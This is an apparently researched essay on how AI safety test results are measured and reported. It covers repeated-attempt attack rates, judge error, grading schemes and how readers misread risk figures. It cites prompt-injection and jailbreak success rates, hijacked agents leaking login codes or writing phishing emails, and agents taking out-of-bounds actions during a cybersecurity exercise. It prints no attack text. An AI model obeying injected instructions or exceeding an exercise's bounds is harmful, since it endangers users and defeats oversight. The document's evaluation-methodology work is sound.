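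Tests of prompt injection show the size of the error. A prompt injection is a malicious instruction hidden in something that an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email. The Decoder reported results for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan:

| Attempts | Measured success rate | Formula with *p* = 4.7% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
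| 100 | 63% | 99% |

Some cases were evidently much harder to break than others. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models these differences with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities between 0 and 1. After many attempts, the share of prompts that have not yet failed shrinks roughly in proportion to *k*<sup>−*α*</sup>, where *k* is the number of attempts and *α* is small if many prompts have almost no chance of failing on any one attempt. In the Gray Swan results, that share fell from 66.4% after ten attempts to 37% after 100, which gives an *α* of about 0.25. If the pattern continued, 1,000 attempts would succeed in about 79% of cases. This is a rough extrapolation from two points, but it is more plausible than the near-certainty the formula gives.

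Extra attempts don't help an attacker when the model's chance of failure is zero. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in one coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, without extra safeguards, the attack success rate was 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200.

In July 2026, Anthropic published newer results in Claude Opus 5's system card, the developer's report on the model's abilities and risks. Prompt injections succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases after one attempt and 2.0% after 15. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the rates were 3.1% and 20.0%. Sol was about 15 times as vulnerable as Opus 5 by the first measure and ten times by the second. Opus 5 did better on both, but the size of its advantage depends on the number of attempts. Anthropic tested its own model without additional safeguards and its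 competitors' models through public interfaces, which may have included such safeguards.

The same system card reports a test in which an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. With filters that checked incoming material for injections, attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 0.09% of attempts and attacks on Opus 5 in 0.18% (both with extended reasoning). At least one attempt succeeded in five of the 40 scenarios for Sonnet and in four for Opus. Counting by scenario therefore reverses the models' ranking, but a difference of one scenario could easily be due to chance, so the per-scenario figures don't support ranking either model first.

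Reporting both rates also shows how concentrated the failures are. In a similar test with a graphical interface and no extra safeguards, Opus 5 failed in 0.54% of 2,800 attempts, or about 15, all in one of the 14 scenarios. If the chance of failure had been 0.54% in every scenario, 200 attempts at each would have produced at least one failure in about nine of them. This result resembles model B's, and an engineer would know which scenario to fix first.

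### Typical use and determined attackers

The single-attempt failure rate on realistic requests estimates how often ordinary users will encounter a failure. An election office needs this figure when deciding whether to recommend a chatbot. Among 1,000 voters who each ask one question, model A would give about 50 wrong answers and model B about 100. Model A would serve these voters better, even though model B would do better against someone who asked 50 times.

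The prompts must also resemble real requests. If a model fails on 20% of prompts about hate and 5% of prompts about crime, the hate prompts may have been harder. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate test in another. If testers had drawn both sets of prompts from real conversations, the two rates would be comparable, and the difference would describe what users experience.

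A rate for many attempts is more relevant when a single success does most of the damage. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon can keep asking and needs only one useful answer, so a developer deciding whether its safeguards are strong enough to release a model should know what a persistent attacker can achieve. The test should include about as many attempts as an attacker could make before somebody stopped them. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own computer may have no practical limit.

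Such tests can overstate the danger to a monitored product. Anthropic calls its adaptive tests deliberately permissive, because the attacker practises on the test scenarios and gets many attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know the details of the system, and repeated attempts make them easier to detect. These differences are a reasonable objection to treating 200-attempt rates as forecasts, but a weaker reason to ignore them, since a safeguard that survives a permissive test will probably also survive when attacks are harder to carry out.

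Some attacks combine the two cases. An attacker can put one injection on a public web page and wait for thousands of agents to read it, which gives the attacker thousands of attempts even though each agent faces only one. At a success rate of 0.2%, an injection read by 1,000 agents would compromise two of them on average.

How much we can conclude from a rate of zero also depends on the amount of testing. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of 129 browser scenarios, with ten attempts at each. If those scenarios were a random sample, the true share of vulnerable scenarios could still be as high as 2.3% at the 95% confidence level. If testers only want to know whether a failure is possible, one example is enough.

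### How a judge's mistakes change the rate

Even a test with the right number of attempts can give a misleading rate if the judge makes mistakes. Let *a* be the true share of responses that are failures. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe responses that it flags by mistake. Flagged failures make up TPR × *a* of all responses, and wrongly flagged safe responses make up FPR × (1 − *a*), so

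expected rate = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how a judge can make two equally safe systems look different. In their example, both systems fail half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of responses from each:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Judge's accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
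| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Expected measured rate | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The true and false positive rates are calculated from the other figures. The judge flags responses from system B more readily, so it catches a larger share of B's failures but also wrongly flags a larger share of B's safe responses. Its overall accuracy doesn't show this difference. Using the same judge for every system therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

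When failures are rare, most of the measured failure rate can come from the judge's mistakes. Suppose a model fails 1% of the time and a judge catches 90% of failures but wrongly flags 5% of safe responses. The measured rate would be 5.9%, and about 85% of the flagged responses would be safe. If an update eliminated every failure, the measured rate would fall only to 5%.

Repeated attempts make a false positive more likely, because the judge has more chances to make one. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe responses and its mistakes are independent, a perfectly safe model has a 63% chance of at least one flag in 100 responses. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of 50 unaltered harmful requests 100 times. A judge that looked only for refusal phrases counted all 50 requests as successful attacks, while a language model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were counted 25.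 Some of the responses were incoherent or unrelated to the request.

The same two judges also differed on 150 cases, which covered 50 requests and three models. The phrase-matching judge counted 144 successes for one type of attack, and the language-model judge counted four. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final responses from one of the three models and found that 31 only restated the request, without refusing or helping. The phrase-matching judge was clearly wrong about many cases, although this doesn't prove that the other judge was right about all of them.

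### Twelve wordings for one judge

When a language model acts as the judge, small changes in the wording of its instructions can change the score. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected responses from six models to the 400 prompts in HarmBench, then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge them under 12 sets of instructions. All 12 used the same definition of harm but differed in whether the judge assessed each claim separately, whether they told it to act as an expert, and how they phrased the same content.

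DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the instructions, while GPT-4.1's varied by only 2.1 points. Most of the variation came from phrasing. Even among instructions of the same type, DeepSeek's rate differed by up to 20.1 points.

The safest and least safe models kept their ranks almost regardless of the instructions, but models in the middle changed order. Zhang repeatedly resampled the prompts, and in 84% of the resamples GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 swapped places under at least some of the instructions. Rewording the instructions might therefore reverse the order of two models that are close in safety, but probably not of two that are far apart.

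The variation was also very uneven across hazards. The harmful-response rate for all the models together varied by 39.6 points on copyright, where people disagree about whether a close paraphrase of a protected text is a violation. No other category varied by more than 5.4 points, and harassment didn't vary at all. Copyright prompts make up a quarter of HarmBench, so they probably account for about four fifths of the overall variation. The headline figure of 24.2 points for DeepSeek therefore shouldn't be read as uncertainty about its answers on weapons. The chemical and biological category varied by only 4.3 points, though this is large compared with its average rate of 5.5%.

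Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment shows how much the instructions matter but not which set is most accurate. It also used one judge model for the main analysis and one response per prompt.

### Eight judges for the same responses

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on attempts to provoke harmful responses. Of these, 66 reported an attack success rate, but only five developed their own definition of harm. Another 23 gave no definition, and most of the rest took one from earlier work or left the decision to the judge. The review covered papers from major academic venues up to June 2025, so it may not describe companies' own testing.

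To see how much this matters, they applied eight judges to the same 1,040 responses, half from Llama 2 7B and half from Llama 3 8B. One of the researchers also labelled every response by hand and found 48 successful attacks (4.6%). The judges gave these rates:

| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 3.5% | 7.7% |

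A developer using the HarmBench classifier would conclude that Llama 3 was safer, and one using the moderation tool would conclude the opposite. The difference was at most a point under the human labels and under each of the other six judges. Only the moderation tool's difference was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

According to the published counts, the moderation tool wrongly flagged 34 of the 494 safe responses from Llama 3 (6.9%) and 11 of the 498 from Llama 2 (2.2%). Most of the wrongly flagged Llama 3 responses were refusals to help make bombs or other weapons, which the tool seems to have flagged because they mentioned weapons. Wording a refusal differently could therefore change a model's score. Chouldechova and colleagues described this problem in their invented example of systems A and B.

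An overall rate can also look accurate because a judge's errors cancel. The moderation tool missed 35 of the 48 successful attacks but added 45 false alarms, so it counted 58 successes and gave a rate of 5.6% instead of 4.6%. Only 13 of the 58 were real. Another judge, a language model asked to rate harm from 1 to 5, missed 16 successful attacks and added 16 false alarms. Its total was exactly right, although a third of the responses it flagged were safe. A tester who compares only the judge's total with the human total would miss these errors.

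The success rate also depended on the cutoff applied to the judge's 1-to-5 scores. Counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%.

The judges agreed on most of the responses. All eight rejected 918 of the 1,040 and accepted ten, leaving 112 in dispute. They also agreed that a second type of attack was far more effective than the first, although the gap ranged from 58 to 91 points. But the disputed responses included 39 of the 48 successful attacks, which were the cases that mattered most. The human labels came from one person applying one definition, and Wan and colleagues treat them as a reference point, not as the truth.

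### Correcting for a judge's errors

If a tester knows a judge's error rates, the formula for the expected rate can be rearranged to estimate the true one:

estimated *a* = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Epidemiologists have used this correction, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, for imperfect medical tests since 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI judges, with error rates estimated from a set of human-labelled responses. If a judge catches 90% of failures, wrongly flags 10% of safe responses and flags 26% of all responses, the estimated true failure rate is (26 − 10) / (90 − 10), or 20%.

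The correction works only if the judge is better than guessing, meaning that its TPR exceeds its FPR, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes. The error rates must also apply to the responses whose results the tester wants to correct. Even then, the correction magnifies uncertainty. If the two rates are 46 points apart, the margin of error more than doubles. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites the result that variance grows with 1/(TPR − FPR)², and warns against applying the correction indiscriminately.

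### The MLCommons judge

The judge in version 1.0 of the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark had an FPR of 37.9% on human-labelled responses, as mentioned earlier. Maple and colleagues report that it also passed 16.4% of the violating responses in that set, so its TPR was 83.6%.

A judge with those error rates would flag at least 37.9% of any large set of responses, even if all of them were safe. But in the benchmark, the judge flagged only 11.08% of responses without attack and 18.65% under attack. Applying the correction to these figures gives impossible true failure rates of −59% and −42%. The judge must have flagged safe responses far less often in the benchmark than in the labelled set. As long as it was more likely to flag violating responses than safe ones, its FPR in the benchmark can't have been much above 11% without attack or 19% under attack.

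The labelled set was quite different from the benchmark. It contained 859 responses to 15 prompts, from 12 systems and ten attacks, and excluded two attacks that MLCommons added later. Nine reviewers labelled the first 40 responses and largely agreed on which were unsafe, but one person labelled the rest. Maple and colleagues say that responses to jailbreaks are harder to judge than responses to ordinary prompts. The labelled set may therefore have contained more responses that were hard to judge, and fewer plain refusals, than the benchmark did.

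The false positive rate is itself a pooled figure, and it changes with the mix of safe responses. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2% of plain refusals and 50% of other safe responses. The same judge would have a false positive rate of 38% if plain refusals made up a quarter of the safe responses, and 10% if they made up five sixths. This could explain the contradiction, but MLCommons hasn't published enough detail to confirm it.

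Readers therefore can't use the published error rates to correct the benchmark's results, or assume that 37.9% of safe responses in the benchmark were wrongly flagged. They also can't assume that the results are accurate, since a false positive rate of 10% would account for most of the 11.08% measured without attack.

MLCommons grades each system by dividing its violation rate by that of a reference system, which Maple and colleagues say is meant to absorb some of the error common to all systems. If the judge has the same error rates on every system, this method preserves the systems' order but not the ratios between their violation rates. Suppose the reference system truly fails 5% of the time and another system fails 15% of the time. The true ratio is 3, which earns the lowest grade, "Poor". With a judge that catches 83.6% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of safe responses, the measured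 rates would be 13.7% and 21.0%. The ratio would shrink to 1.5, and the system would be graded "Fair".

A more reliable check would be to label a random sample of the responses behind the published figures, separately for each system and for prompts with and without attacks. The samples would need to be large. With 200 safe responses from one system and an FPR of about 10%, the margin of error for the FPR would be 4 percentage points, which alone would add about 5 points of uncertainty to the corrected failure rate. MLCommons plans a larger labelled set and a new judge for version 1.1.

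## How officials and the public read risk figures

Readers can misunderstand even a carefully measured failure rate. Researchers have studied how people read such figures in medicine, weather forecasting and climate science, but have done very little of this work on AI tests. Findings from those fields show which mistakes people tend to make, but they are a weaker guide to how often readers of AI scores make the same mistakes.

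### Readers of AI scores

One of the few studies of AI scores comes from Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*. They built a public dashboard that grades 18 models on four risks named in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, using items from 19 existing benchmarks. Then they asked 21 people to explore it without guidance and to rate their own understanding from 1 to 5:

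| What participants said they understood | Ratings of 4 or 5, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| What the score means | 20 |
| Whether they were looking at an average or a worst case | 17 |
| How to treat missing evidence | 12 |
| Whether an overall score is enough to call a company safe | 12 |
| What the score does not represent | 10 |

At least ten people were confident they knew what the score meant but not what it left out. The researchers used a small convenience sample, and people often overrate their understanding, so the true picture could be worse. The gap matters on this dashboard because switching from average to worst-case results lowers the models' scores by 14 to 37 points.

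*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) tested how people use an AI's accuracy rate. Participants read transcripts from a game show and guessed which contestant was telling the truth, with advice from an AI. Random guessing would succeed a third of the time, and the worst AI was right only 20% of the time. People who relied on that AI without knowing its accuracy did worse than they had on their own, and their performance recovered once the researchers told them.

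That result is encouraging, but the researchers gave participants a figure for the specific task in front of them, which safety scores rarely provide. Participants read a disclosure that the AI had been right in one of five sets, "which is equal to a 20% accuracy rate". They could easily understand this, but one success in five is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from under 1% to about 72%.

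Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people in technical, developer and policy roles for *Evaluation Cards* and found that they needed different details from the same results. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) argues that parents, clinicians and policymakers are unlikely to consult leaderboards or technical papers. Neither claim shows how well people understand a score, and no published experiment seems to have tested this with policymakers.

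### A percentage of what?

The reference class of a percentage is the set of things it is a percentage of. People who don't know the reference class tend to assume one, often without noticing. A psychiatrist used to tell patients they had a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem if they took Prozac, meaning three to five of every ten patients had one. Many patients thought something would go wrong in 30–50% of their sexual encounters.

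Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), who recount this case in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, tested the same confusion with weather forecasts. They asked 750 people in public places in five cities whether a 30% chance of rain tomorrow means rain in 30% of the region, for 30% of the time, or on 30% of days like tomorrow. Meteorologists mean the last of these, which one person in Milan called "most absurd". About two thirds of people in New York chose the meteorologists' meaning, but only a fifth to a third did in Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens, where the most popular answer was 30% of the time.

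Familiarity with the forecasts helped only a little. Dutch forecasters had published rain probabilities since 1975, yet people in Amsterdam did no better than those in other European cities. People who had lived with such forecasts for more of their lives were slightly more likely to choose the right answer (a correlation of 0.2). Americans understand the percentage less well than the New York result suggests. Psychologist Susan Joslyn later questioned 450 college students, according to Sharon Begley, and the University of Washington (2009) reported that many people still thought the percentage meant the share of the area or time in which it would rain.

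The misreading barely affected what people said they would do. Those who understood the forecast would take an umbrella at a 56% chance of rain on average, compared with 54% for those who thought of time and 51% for those who thought of area. With AI failure rates, a wrong reference class can make a much bigger difference. Suppose 1,000 people each have four conversations with a chatbot and ask five questions in each, and failures occur at random:

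| What a 5% failure rate counts | What happens to the 1,000 users |
|---|---|
| Answers | 1,000 wrong answers, and about 640 users get at least one |
| Conversations | 200 conversations with a failure, affecting about 185 users |
| Users | 50 users affected |
| Test prompts | Unknown without knowing how often people ask the prompts that fail |

Official wording can leave unclear what a percentage refers to. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that models complete a class of cybersecurity tasks "50% of the time on average". This could describe a model that always completes the same half of the tasks and never the others, or one that completes every task on half of its attempts. Retrying failed tasks would help only the second model.

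Another of the institute's tests shows how the choice of unit can change a headline. Xinhua's *部分美国AI模型在测试中被发现持续实施有害行为* ("Some US AI models found in tests to persist in harmful behaviour") reported that AI agents took 19 actions clearly outside the bounds of a cybersecurity exercise. These occurred in 10 of 122 runs and came from two of the seven models. A journalist could accurately write that 8% of runs went out of bounds or that 29% of models did. The testers had opened internet access and switched off some safeguards, so none of these figures estimates how often the public products behave this way.

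In *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measures agent hijacking by the percentage of scenarios in which a prompt injection attack succeeded. CAISI explains that it chose the best of 31 public attacks for each combination of model, attacker's goal and route of attack, so readers can tell that the figure describes the risk from a capable attacker rather than from an average email.

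Explanations of probabilities can also make the confusion worse. The Dutch weather institute's website once described each range of probabilities by how much of the country would get rain, such as "in some places" for 30–70%. Its introduction described the same percentages as the meteorologist's degree of certainty. Readers who looked up the explanation could therefore come away with two wrong ideas of what the percentages referred to.

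### Relative and absolute risk

A relative risk is one rate divided by another, and an absolute difference is one rate minus another. If one model fails on 2 of 10,000 requests and another fails on 1, the first is twice as likely to fail, and it produces one extra failure per 10,000 requests.

The British contraceptive pill scare is the best-known example of the harm that reporting a risk ratio without the absolute risks can do. In October 1995, the UK's Committee on Safety of Medicines warned that newer types of pill roughly doubled the risk of blood clots compared with older ones, and the news media repeated the warning. In a 2007 review, Gigerenzer, Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and others put the increase at about one extra case per 7,000 women. Many women stopped taking the pill, although pregnancy carries a higher risk of clots than the newer pills did. The review cites an estimate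 of 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales the following year.

The 1995 case doesn't show how much of the alarm came from the ratio, because we can't know how people would have reacted to a differently worded letter. Experiments support part of the explanation. A 2011 Cochrane review of 35 studies found that people judged the same treatment benefit to be larger and more persuasive when they read it as a relative reduction instead of an absolute one, but they didn't understand it any better.

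Government AI testers have used ratios too. CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. NIST's press release *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were "on average, 12 times more likely" than leading US models to follow malicious instructions. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) repeated the figure and reported a congressman's hope that the evaluation would help a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices.

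The press release doesn't give the two rates behind the ratio. The US rate can't have been above 8.3%, because 12 times anything higher would exceed 100%, but 60% against 5% and 1.2% against 0.1% would both fit. Two trade publications give rates for some of the individual tests. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, covers login codes and political narratives, and Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* covers phishing. The jailbreaking figures come from NIST:

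| Behaviour and DeepSeek model | DeepSeek | US models | Ratio | Extra cases per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked agent tried to send out login codes (R1) | 37% | 4% | 9 | 33 |
| Hijacked agent wrote phishing emails (V3.1) | 48% | 0% | none | 48 |
| Answered openly malicious requests under a jailbreak (R1-0528) | 94% | 8% | 12 | 86 |
| Repeated misleading state narratives in English (V3.1) | 5% | 2–3% | about 2 | 2–3 |
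| Repeated misleading state narratives in Chinese (V3.1) | 12% | 2–3% | 4–6 | 9–10 |

The security gaps are large by either measure, so the ratio did not make a trivial difference look alarming here. It could still confuse readers, because the only security percentages in the press release, 94% and 8% for jailbreaking, also happen to give a ratio of about 12. Readers could easily attach them to the hijacking claim, which came from a different test. No ratio can be calculated for phishing emails because the leading US model never wrote one, although this is one of the clearest differences in the table.

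NIST also announced that DeepSeek's models repeated "four times as many" misleading narratives as the US models. In English, the difference was only two or three answers in 100, and most of the problem was in Chinese. Without those details, the ratio sounds like a milder version of the 12-fold security gap.

The phrase "on average" is also ambiguous when a ratio covers several tests. Suppose a model fails on 30% of one test and 21% of another, and its rival fails on 10% and 1%. The ratios are 3 and 21, which average 12. But the model's average failure rate is 25.5% and its rival's is 5.5%, a ratio of 4.6.

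Ratios do have one advantage for AI tests, because the ratio between two models may carry over to ordinary use better than their absolute rates, which apply only to the benchmark's own prompts. If one email in 10,000 contained a hijacking attempt like those in the login-code test, DeepSeek's R1 would try to leak codes about 37 times per million emails and the US models about four times. The ratio is the same as in the test, but the extra risk is 33 per million instead of 33 per 100. Stating the absolute risk for users requires an estimate of how often attacks occur. A publisher without one can at least give both test rates beside the ratio.

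### Counts and percentages

Some researchers recommend replacing percentages with natural frequencies, which are counts of cases from one starting group. These counts help most when a reader has to combine several rates. The 2007 review describes 160 gynaecologists who were told that 1% of women screened have breast cancer, that 90% of these women test positive, and that 9% of women without cancer also test positive. Only 21% of the doctors correctly chose about one in ten as the chance that a woman with a positive test has cancer. After a training session on using counts, 87% did.

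The counts make the arithmetic easy to follow. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 9 of them test positive, and about 89 of the other 990 also test positive. So 9 of the 98 women who test positive have cancer. Counts also simplify the earlier example of an AI judge checking for rare failures. If 10 of 1,000 responses are failures, the judge flags 9 of them along with about 50 safe ones.

The doctors' improvement came with teaching, so counts alone probably help less. In 2017, McDowell and Jacobs pooled experiments on problems of this kind and found that about 4% of people solved them when given probabilities and 24% when given counts (natural frequencies), so most people still got them wrong even with counts.

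For a single risk, the case for counts is weaker. In a 2011 randomised trial, Woloshin and Schwartz tested several formats for presenting the benefits and harms of drugs, and people understood percentages slightly better than counts out of 1,000. Counts can also mislead when their denominators differ. In a 1997 experiment by Kimihiko Yamagishi, people rated a cancer that kills 1,286 of every 10,000 people as riskier than one that kills 24.14 of every 100, although the second is nearly twice as deadly. Readers could make the same mistake with a table that lists one model's failures per 1,000 and another's per 100.

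Publishers can easily report a result as both a percentage and a count. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) audited chatbots with 420 multi-message attacks and reported that 145 succeeded, also giving the result as 35% and roughly one in three. The counts let readers see that the percentage is a share of attacks and that the sample was a few hundred. The centre also warned that the pooled figure combines systems that nearly always refuse with others that behave very differently, a difference that the pooled figure could not show in any format.

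### Probability words

Officials often avoid numbers and write that something is likely or probable. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, defines "very likely" as a probability above 90% and "unlikely" as one below 33%. Budescu, Broomell and Por gave 223 people sentences from the panel's 2007 report and asked what probabilities the report's authors had in mind. The answers varied widely and were too close to 50%. Many people took "very likely" to mean much less than 90%, even when they could consult the panel's table of definitions.

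Budescu and other colleagues repeated the experiment in 24 countries and 17 languages and published the results in 2014. People's estimates were again less extreme than the definitions, but they came closer when the sentence itself included the range, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". A definition elsewhere in the document seems to help much less, presumably because few readers look back at it.

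AI testers also use words to express uncertainty. In the summary of its assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, CAISI writes that the model "appears potentially more robust" against hijacking and jailbreaking than other Chinese open-weight models CAISI evaluated. In the section on hijacking, CAISI writes that the model is "probably more robust" than other open-weight models. The second comparison covers a wider group of models, and most readers would find "probably" stronger than "appears potentially". A minister's adviser who read only the summary and an engineer who read only the later section could have different degrees of confidence in the same tests.

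The climate findings probably apply to such sentences, because the words are ordinary English and the readers are similar. Readers may misread them to a different degree, though, because people's opinions about climate change affect how they read the panel's reports.

### One-word grades

A grade hides even more than a probability word if readers don't know what range it covers. Until September 2024, England's school inspectorate, Ofsted, gave each state school an overall grade of outstanding, good, requires improvement or inadequate. Pressure for change had grown after the suicide in January 2023 of Ruth Perry, a head teacher, to which a coroner found an inspection had contributed. The inspectors had judged her school good in four areas, inadequate in leadership, largely over safeguarding, and inadequate overall. In effect, the overall grade was the lowest of the area grades, so parents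 who saw only that grade couldn't tell whether the school had failed in one area or in all of them.

The government dropped the overall grade, and in November 2025 Ofsted introduced report cards that rate several areas separately on a five-point scale, from "urgent attention" to "exceptional". Each area still gets a short label, and Ofsted reports separately whether a school meets safeguarding standards. The change followed a public dispute rather than an experiment, so it doesn't show that parents understand the new cards better.

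The MLCommons grades have a similar problem, because nearly all of them depend on a reference system. A system is "Good" if its violation rate is between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference system's, so the absolute rates that count as "Good" depend on how often the reference fails:

| Reference system fails on | "Good" covers |
|---|---|
| 1% of responses | 0.5% to 1.5% |
| 10% of responses | 5% to 15% |
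| 20% of responses | 10% to 30% |

*AILuminate* (2025), which introduced the grades, describes "Good" as performance similar to the reference. A reader who knows the word from school reports or hotel reviews would probably read it as a judgment of quality. If the reference system fails on a fifth of responses, a system that fails on more than a quarter can still be graded "Good".

The grades can also put hazards in a misleading order. Suppose the reference system's failure rates matched the averages without attack that Maple and colleagues reported, 1.56% for violent crimes and 20.31% for sexual content. A system that failed on 5% of the violent-crime prompts would then be "Poor" on that hazard, while one that failed on 10% of the sexual-content prompts would be "Very Good". There may be good reasons to be stricter about violent crimes, but this difference would come from the reference system's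 performance rather than a deliberate choice.

"Excellent" is the only grade with an absolute threshold, a violation rate of at most 0.1%. The jailbreak benchmark has 264 prompts, so a single failure when no attack is used gives a rate of 0.38%, and a system must pass every prompt to earn the grade. Even if the prompts were a random sample of harmful requests, a perfect record would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.1%, more than ten times the threshold.

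MLCommons grades systems by their ratio to a reference system, partly to reduce the effect of its judge's errors. Publishing the reference system's rate with each grade would keep that comparison and show readers roughly what the grade means. *AILuminate* lists misread score graphics and skipped disclaimers among the benchmark's known risks, so the rate would need to appear beside the grade rather than in a footnote.

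Absolute grades avoid the reference problem, but a small difference in score near a cutoff can still change the grade. The dashboard that Emmerson and colleagues built divides its 100-point scale into 15 letter grades. In the published version, Anthropic scored 73.3 for cyberattacks, a B, and 73.5 overall, a B+, though the scores differ by only 0.2 points. OpenAI's overall score of 67.5 was also a B, even though it was 5.8 points below Anthropic's cyberattack score. The dashboard prints the number below each letter, so people who read both are less likely to be misled.

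### Uncertainty and trust

Officials sometimes leave out margins of error because they worry that admitting uncertainty will reduce the public's trust. Van der Bles and colleagues tested this in five experiments published in 2020, with 5,780 participants in total. One experiment ran on the BBC News website. Participants read about figures such as unemployment or migration, with or without a statement of uncertainty. When the statement gave a numerical range, people recognised that the figure was less certain, but their trust in it and in its source fell only slightly. Vague wording, such as saying that there is some uncertainty around the estimate, reduced trust more.

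This suggests that a tester could report "14%, probably between 12% and 16%" and lose little of readers' trust. But the experiments used statistics from sources with no obvious product to sell. Readers may react differently when a company reports on the safety of its own model, and they could see a wide range as evasive or as unusually honest.

Readers also need to know what a range means. In CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, the error bars on the charts of capability over time are 95% confidence intervals, but those on most of the other charts are standard errors, which are about half as wide. The captions explain this, but someone who compared two charts without reading them would think the second set of results was twice as precise as it is. Even specialists misread error bars. In 2005, Belia and colleagues asked 473 published researchers to judge when two results with error bars differ significantly,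 and many misjudged both kinds of bar.

### Fact boxes

Schwartz and Woloshin developed the drug facts box, a one-page table that gives the outcomes for people who took a drug and for people who didn't. With Gilbert Welch, they tested it in two randomised trials, published in 2009, with about 450 US adults in total. Everyone saw real drug advertisements. One group also got the usual page of small print, and the other got fact boxes instead. The first trial compared two heartburn drugs, and the second included a statin, a drug that lowers the risk of heart attacks:

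| Result | Fact box | Small print |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised that one heartburn drug was much more effective | 70% | 8% |
| Recognised that the two drugs had similar side effects | 80% | 38% |
| Chose the more effective drug | 68% | 31% |
| Gave the statin's benefit correctly | 72% | 9% |

Most people without a box overestimated the statin's benefit at least tenfold. These effects are very large for a change of layout and are the best evidence that ordinary readers can use a table of absolute risks. However, the boxes were compared with advertisers' small print, which is easy to improve on. Their numbers also came from trials that measured what happened to patients, whereas an AI benchmark measures responses to test prompts. A box with the same layout could therefore make much weaker evidence look equally solid.

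The boxes also worked partly because they were short. In experiments published in 2007, Ellen Peters and colleagues showed hospital comparisons to about 300 people. People understood more and chose the better hospital more often when they saw only the most relevant quality measures. Those less comfortable with numbers benefited most. A safety report that gives equal space to every hazard in every language may therefore be less useful to many readers than one that gives a few results first.

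More evidence doesn't necessarily help officials. Baekgaard and colleagues (2019) gave 954 Danish politicians simple figures comparing service providers, some labelled as public and some as private. The politicians were more likely to misread the figures when the right answer conflicted with their views on privatisation. The researchers expected additional evidence to correct this, but it made the politicians rely more on their prior views. The experiment didn't involve AI, but people who decide on AI policy often have equally firm views about particular companies and countries. A long list of separate scores would give them more results to pick from to support those views.

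## Reporting test results so that policymakers can use them

Governments have written most of their guidance on AI testing for the people who run the tests, and much less for the officials who have to act on the results.

### What current guidance covers

The US standards agency NIST has drafted a guide to automated benchmarks, AI 800-2. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced the draft in January 2026, names technical staff as the guide's main audience. One of the guide's three parts covers analysing and reporting results, and NIST invited people who use such reports, including procurement specialists, to comment by 31 March. The guide was still a draft in July, when testers from other governments cited it. NIST has since asked for comments on an evaluation framework called TEVV-Athlon, published in August (NIST, 2026), and on a draft about uplift studies,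 which measure how much an AI system helps people carry out a task. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the uplift draft in November.

NIST AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), draws a distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy that affects almost every score. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the exact questions in a test, and generalised accuracy is performance on all the similar questions the test could have included.

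Suppose a model always fails on 10 of a benchmark's 100 prompts and never on the other 90. Testers who send each prompt 50 times will know the model's failure rate on this benchmark almost exactly. But they have tried only 100 prompts, so the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate on prompts of this kind runs from about 5.5% to 17.4%, and sending the same prompts again won't narrow it. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, points out that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. An official who cares about future users usually needs the generalised figure, with its wider margin of error.

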